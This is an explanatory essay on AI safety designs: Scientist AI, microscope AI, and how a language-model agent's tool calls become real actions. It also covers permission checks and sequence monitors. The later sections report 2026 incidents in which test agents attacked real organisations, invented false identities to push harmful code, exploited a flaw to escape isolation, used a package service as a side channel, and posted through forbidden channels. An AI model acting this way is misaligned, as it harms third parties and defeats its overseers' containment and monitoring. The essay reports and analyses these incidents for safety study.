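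### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

For most questions about the world, nobody can write a complete specification or supply a proof. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work usually wants a reliable probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

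Bengio et al. propose that Scientist AI could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, it could answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but it separates the prediction from its effects through the question the AI answers, rather than by erasing the answer before anyone reads it.

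*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the predictor at the center of this system. One requirement is that the training data record statements in text as claims someone made. If an advertisement calls a drug safe, the data record only that the manufacturer claimed it was safe. A model trained to imitate the advertisement would learn to write similar claims, whereas the predictor should learn to explain why the manufacturer made the claim and how likely it is to be true.

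Another requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of the predictor's answers never influence its training. The data are fixed, as in postdictive learning, and developers must not use the results of deployment to choose between later predictors. This rules out some ordinary business practices, such as releasing two versions and keeping the one customers prefer, because that would select a predictor for its effects on people.

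Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much the answer would increase the risk of harm by comparing the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without it. Suppose the probability of a specified harm is 0.001 if the system withholds the answer and 0.01 if it releases the answer. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer. The predictor supplies these probabilities, so the guardrail also depends on the predictor's honesty.

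The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would be very hard to produce by accident, because it would have to understate the risk of harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required errors in a particular direction on 100 questions, and each error happened independently with probability one half, the chance of all 100 would be $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are.

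The argument could fail if the errors in this example had a common cause, such as a hidden goal, because they then wouldn't be independent and the tiny probability wouldn't apply. Hubinger raised much the same issue in his argument with Byrnes, where he said that a system with a simple goal of its own might be easy for training to find. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that favors such a system. The remaining disagreement is whether training could favor one indirectly, because it is simple or because its goal helps it predict well.

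In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a predictor might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The safety result for the predictor doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people misusing accurate answers. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal.

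Another danger is that people could turn the predictor into part of an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the probability that each of 1,024 actions would achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues want such programs to be open to inspection and subject to the guardrail. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the plan would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

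LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal argument for the system's safety that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. It states what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero is also researching agentic versions, which the current safety result doesn't cover.

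### Reading the model instead of its answers

Microscope AI goes further by not having the model give answers at all. Developers train a model to predict data, then study its internal workings to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge themselves and never put the model in charge of a task. The idea is associated with Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. It resembles Byrnes's suggestion that operators leave a postdictive learner alone until training has permanently ended.

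Suppose a model has learned to predict which compounds damage the liver. Used as an oracle, it would receive the name of a new compound and answer "yes" or "no". With microscope AI, researchers would look for the pattern behind its predictions, perhaps a chemical group that becomes toxic when the body breaks it down. They could then test that pattern in a laboratory on compounds they chose.

The output is a human description of part of the model, so the model can't choose a message for a particular reader, as an oracle can with every answer. Researchers could still misunderstand what they find, or discover something dangerous, such as how to make a poison. They could also recreate the incentive to deceive if they changed the training whenever they disliked what they saw, because training might then favor models whose internal workings only looked harmless.

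The central assumption of microscope AI is that people can read a model's knowledge accurately. A model with 8 billion weights would take about 250 years to inspect at one weight per second, and a weight means almost nothing alone. Researchers therefore need tools that find meaningful patterns spread across many weights. Even with perfect tools, they could use only the knowledge that people can understand, and they would lose the model's speed. Microscope AI would suit a scientist looking for a new principle much better than a power company that needs a decision every second.

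Microscope AI is still a proposal within interpretability research, with no dedicated programme like those at ARIA and LawZero. Scientist AI uses a little of the same idea, since it could return the intermediate statements behind a probability so that people could examine its reasoning.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What leaves the system, and who receives it | Incentive or ability removed | What people must assume | Danger that remains |
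|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | One item from a short list goes to the operators. | The ability to send a message that leads to escape | Every listed answer is safe to read, and the oracle cares about only one answer at a time. | One choice can settle an important decision. |
| Counterfactual oracle | A forecast goes to an automatic scorer in an erasure, and otherwise to the operators. | The reward for influencing readers | Erasures work, and the oracle can't manipulate the scorer or the random device. | People may rely on the forecast after reading it has changed the outcome. |
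| Boxed myopic agent | Text goes to an operator in a sealed room. | The reward for gaining power outside the room | Influence can't leave the room and return during an episode, and harmful world models need more memory. | The operator may act on a convincing wrong answer. |
| Machine-checked output | A program, design or theorem goes to a checker with its proof, and then to users. | The reward for persuading inspectors or passing only selected tests | The checker, specification and any world model are right. | The output may cause harm that the specification or world model leaves out. |
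| Scientist AI | Probabilities go through a guardrail to people or other software. | The reward for changing the world through predictions | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favor them. | Predictions may be honestly wrong, and people may misuse them or build agents around them. |
| Microscope AI | Descriptions of what the model has learned go to researchers. | The opportunity to choose messages for a reader | The tools show accurately what the model knows. | Researchers may misread the model or find dangerous knowledge. |

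## The output channel of language-model agents

Most designs that restrict an AI's output have a person or a trusted checker examine each answer before it takes effect. In a language-model agent, by contrast, the model usually produces a long series of commands, and software carries out many of them before anyone reads them. The model produces only text, so its effect on the world depends on the software that receives the text.

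### From text to action

Suppose Maya asks an office assistant to arrange a one-hour budget meeting with Tom and Priya on Thursday. The assistant consists of a language model and a runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model and carries out its commands. The runtime has one tool for reading calendars and another for creating events. Maya's request goes through these steps:

1. The runtime assembles a prompt from her request, descriptions of the tools and any notes saved from earlier work, and gives it to the model.
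2. The model writes a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format, such as `read_calendars(Maya, Tom, Priya, Thursday)`.
3. The runtime parses the text, which means it picks out the tool's name and the details. If the model had written "I'll look at their calendars" instead, the runtime would have found no command to carry out.
4. The runtime checks the call against its permissions. Maya's company lets the assistant read staff calendars, so the call passes.
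5. The runtime executes the call by sending a request to the calendar service.
6. The runtime adds the result to the prompt as text. All three people are free at 10:00.
7. The model writes another call, this time to create an event. The runtime's rules treat new events as sensitive, so it shows Maya the details and waits. She approves, and the calendar service creates the event and emails invitations to Tom and Priya.
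8. The runtime adds a confirmation to the prompt. The model writes "Your meeting is at 10:00 on Thursday", which contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

The intended output channel could be said to end at any of several points.

| Possible end of the channel | The output, on this view | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | A line asking for a new event | The runtime parses and checks it. |
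| The permission check | The call that Maya approved | The calendar service carries it out. |
| The tool's effect | A new event in the calendar | The service emails Tom and Priya. |
| The people it reaches | Two invitations | Tom cancels a dentist's appointment so that he can attend. |

The choice matters because the event tool also sends emails, possibly to people outside the company. The assistant's designers may have overlooked this and thought of the tool only as a way to edit a calendar. A call can therefore have effects they didn't intend, even if all the software works correctly.

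A similar distinction comes from billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, an exploratory post by a newcomer to control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. The post separates the output channel, which sends signals, from the actuators, which turn signals into physical effects. In a simple linear model, the state of the world changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = Mx_t + Bu_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $M$ describes how the world changes without the agent, $u_t$ is the agent's output and $B$ represents the actuators. In Maya's assistant, the tool call is $u_t$, and the tools and the calendar service are part of $B$. If her company adds an email tool, $B$ changes, and the same model can affect more people.

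The post also distinguishes between achieving a large effect through an existing interface, as when an agent persuades Maya to cancel a project, and widening the interface, as when an agent gets the password to another computer.

### Permissions and sequences of actions

Many permission systems check one action at a time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), they block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and keeping human approval for high-impact actions.

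Checks on individual actions can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose Maya's assistant is allowed to read a confidential budget and edit her team's public web page. Each action is acceptable alone, but the assistant could combine them to publish the budget. With 50 permitted actions, there are $50^5$, or 312.5 million, possible sequences of five actions, so nobody can review them all in advance.

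OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. It tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. The replays couldn't reproduce the original cases exactly, so they give only a rough idea of how well the monitor would work on new cases.

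### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the interface between the model and the runtime, which it calls the Cartesian cut, as the most important design choice in these systems. What the model learned in training is on one side, and the tools, permissions, saved memory and rules for when to retry or stop are on the other. These rules can influence the model's choices only if the runtime writes them into the prompt.

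The paper contrasts this arrangement with the brain, where prediction evolved because it helps an animal control its behavior. The brain's circuits for prediction, memory and movement constantly exchange signals. Developers of language models start with prediction and add control afterwards. This works surprisingly well because human text records the results of people's actions, including successful procedures and corrected mistakes. A model trained on this text produces good first guesses about how to divide up a task.

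A strong cut makes an agent easier to supervise because every command passes through one narrow interface in a readable form, so developers can log it, block it or limit how often the model may repeat it. But the interface also loses information. If the model's internal calculations indicate that Tom's calendar may be out of date, the runtime can take this into account only if the model states it in text or includes it in a tool call.

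Small changes to the runtime, such as a new prompt format, can change what the model does. A model may look less capable than it is until someone improves its tools, which makes it harder to test for dangerous abilities in advance. The reasoning a model writes alongside its tool calls can mislead developers, because it may not describe the calculations that produced those calls.

A model trained on records of people's actions may also be poor at judging the results of its own, which lets mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time.

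### Three places to put control

In the paper's terms, control is exogenous if it lies outside the learned model and endogenous if it lies inside. This distinction gives three design pathways, which differ in how much control the model has.

| Pathway | Where control lies | How it would arrange Maya's meeting | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | It suggests 10:00, and Maya creates the event. | It can help with planning and checking without acting on its own. | People may rely on it too much, and its advice may be persuasive but wrong. |
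| Cartesian agents | Partly in the model and partly in the runtime | The model writes a tool call, which the runtime checks and executes. | Developers can build it quickly from existing tools and restrict it at the interface. | It is sensitive to details of the runtime, and errors accumulate over long tasks. |
| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | It has learned when to check a calendar, ask Maya or try again. | It should adapt better to feedback and surprises. | People have fewer places to inspect or restrict it, so its own aims matter more. |

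The paper gives Scientist AI as an example of a bounded service. Its examples of steps towards integrated agents include MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and uses the model to plan, and robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Such systems need a lot of interaction data, which is expensive to collect, and developers have not deployed them as widely as agents that call tools.

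The paper contains no new experiments, so the benefits and drawbacks in the table are expected rather than measured. It leaves open which pathway will prevail. Developers will have less reason to move control into the model if Cartesian agents can become reliable on long tasks regardless of runtime details. If people can find ways to inspect integrated agents as they become more autonomous, moving control into the model will reduce oversight less.

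### Control that leaks through advice

A bounded service can influence what happens even if it has no tools. Suppose it suggests 10:00 and doesn't mention that everyone is also free at 14:00. Maya creates the event herself, but the service has in effect chosen the time. If she accepts every suggestion, she is like the operator who always obeys, and the service controls the result.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this as control leaking through recommendations. It can happen without any attempt to manipulate the user, because people may stop checking a system that is usually right. A slight but consistent bias could also harm many people if they all use the same service. Removing an agent's tools therefore moves much of the remaining risk into what it tells people, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with their example of Alice.

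The paper supports this claim with earlier research on automation but doesn't measure how much control leaks in practice. The amount probably varies with the task. Maya can check a proposed meeting time by looking at three calendars, but she would find it much harder to check a recommendation between two cancer treatments.

### Control that training moves into the model

Reinforcement learning can move control from the runtime into the model. Suppose the runtime stops after three failed attempts to book a room and prompts Maya for instructions. If developers reward the model for completed bookings, it might learn to try another building or change the time before it reaches the limit. The rule would still exist, but the model's learned behavior would determine more of what happens.

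The paper predicts the same change in how agents choose tools, update their memory and recover from errors. The boundary between agent and environment is part of the running system, so it can stay in place however developers trained the model. But the runtime's rules will determine less of the agent's behavior. This could make the agent more dependable on long tasks, but also more likely to exploit gaps in its reward or in the runtime's checks. The paper concludes that limits at the interface can't replace aligning the model.

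Two of OpenAI's observations fit this account. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, while a model designed for very long tasks often kept trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that one reinforcement learning run increasingly produced agents that probed the limits of their tools and environment, and that training then reinforced this behavior. These observations come from investigations of particular models, so they don't show how often reinforcement learning has this effect.

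### The cut and the older boundary

The Cartesian boundary divides an agent from the world, while the Cartesian cut divides a model from the software that controls it. If the agent is Maya's whole assistant, its action is to create an event, and the tool call is an internal message. If the agent is the model alone, the tool call is its action, and the environment includes the runtime as well as the calendar and Tom.

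Information can cross the tool-call interface without crossing the older boundary around the assistant, or the other way around. When the model saves a note for later, the text passes through the interface but stays inside the assistant. When a difficult calculation makes the computer's fan louder, the sound crosses the older boundary without passing through the interface.

The runtime also provides a weaker barrier than the ideal boundary. In a POMDP, the agent can't change its set of permitted actions, $A$, because $A$ is part of the problem's definition. But a runtime's permissions are data on a computer, so an agent that can edit files there may be able to change what it can do next. A theorist could represent this by moving the permissions into the state $S$, but the barrier would then be part of the world the agent acts on.

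### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 test the claim that intended outputs are harder to make safe than the boundary. Most happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a practice system, often with some of the public version's safeguards switched off.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed agents to use the open Internet while they attacked a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained series, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

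The agents used a permitted channel that had a wider reach than intended. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from the isolated test computers. AISI had provided Internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. In its account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the Internet.

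In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the models in their experiments to persuade. The case shows that an agent can deceive people on its own initiative to complete a task, but not how often this happens.

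AISI has not determined when the agent recognised that its actions were real. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible without exceeding its limits. But AISI also found unsanctioned behavior in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. The models had permission to attack simulated networks that their instructions described as offline, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the Internet connection open.

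These cases involved both a failure of isolation and a permitted channel with wider reach. The isolation was already missing when the agents started, so commands of a kind the tests allowed reached real computers. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had false information about where they were.

That explanation doesn't cover everything the models did. Opus 4.7 continued after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, and in some runs it did so because it took the real company to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real Internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. The models took different tests, so the results don't show that newer models behave better, or what each model would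 have done with correct information from the start.

OpenAI reports that in tests at Irregular, one of its models with similar instructions had permission to attack a simulated target but broke into a real website whose domain matched the target's fictional name. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Here too, isolation failed, and permitted commands reached systems outside the simulation.

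**Hugging Face.** OpenAI allowed its agents to install software packages through an internal service but not to use the Internet directly. The agents still reached parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) says the agents got Internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

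This was a much clearer failure of isolation than the other test incidents, because the agents broke through a barrier. But it also involved a permitted channel, the package service. The agents used the same service to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. OpenAI calls similar contacts between agents during training "side channels". The unintended messages shared equipment with the intended channel, just as the timing of an answer does in the sealed room.

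In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The reports differ about why the agents did it. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI later included both motives in its account. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't examine the earlier incidents during training or the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the explanation of how isolation first failed comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI could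 also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

According to OpenAI, it told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model also posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model had got past restrictions on outside access. It also had conflicting instructions, since those supplied with the task said to post results on GitHub.

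The post contained a useful method for training a small language model in fewer steps. It went out through a forbidden channel, but its content was apparently harmless. The opposite case would be a dangerous answer shown on an approved screen. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI agents that were allowed to read websites but not write to them posted messages on a German programming wiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Express Tribune (2026) describes this kind of behavior as closer to spam than to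 hacking, and reports that a researcher identified 18 more websites the agents had used.

The wiki is a borderline case because reading a website already involves sending it a request. The posts could count as a failure of isolation if the designers' intentions define the channel, since the route was unintended, or as use of a permitted channel with wider reach if the channel includes everything the software lets through.

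### How the incidents bear on the ranking

The incidents are evidence against the view that the boundary between agent and environment is already a solved part of the problem. At Irregular, nobody noticed an open connection, and at OpenAI, agents got past barriers meant to contain them. Much of the argument that intended outputs are the harder part depends on containment working, and it failed in both cases.

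They also make the two halves harder to separate. None of the reports attributes an escape to radio noise, heat or random memory errors. The agents acted through tool calls, even when they exploited software flaws to reach places their developers had closed off. Someone who thinks intended outputs are the harder problem can point out that the agents used the permitted channel to open other routes. A critic can reply that better isolation would have stopped the same commands from reaching real systems.

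Of these incidents, AISI's most strongly supports the ranking, because stronger barriers around the test computers would not have stopped actions over an Internet connection that AISI had deliberately opened. AISI now plans finer controls on that connection and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Tighter controls could make the tests less realistic, so AISI faces a version of the trade-off in the usefulness argument. But it can allow partial access by permitting downloads from approved sites and blocking other connections.

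OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. To address both, OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, and it has trained a model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, which moves some of the control into the model. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

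Counting incidents can't show which kind of failure is more common. Testers often told the agents to attack and ran them with reduced safeguards, so the agents' behavior may not represent ordinary use. Some failures are also easier to detect than others. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic, but harmful advice on an approved screen would not trigger that kind of alarm.

Breaches of the boundary can go unnoticed for months. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.
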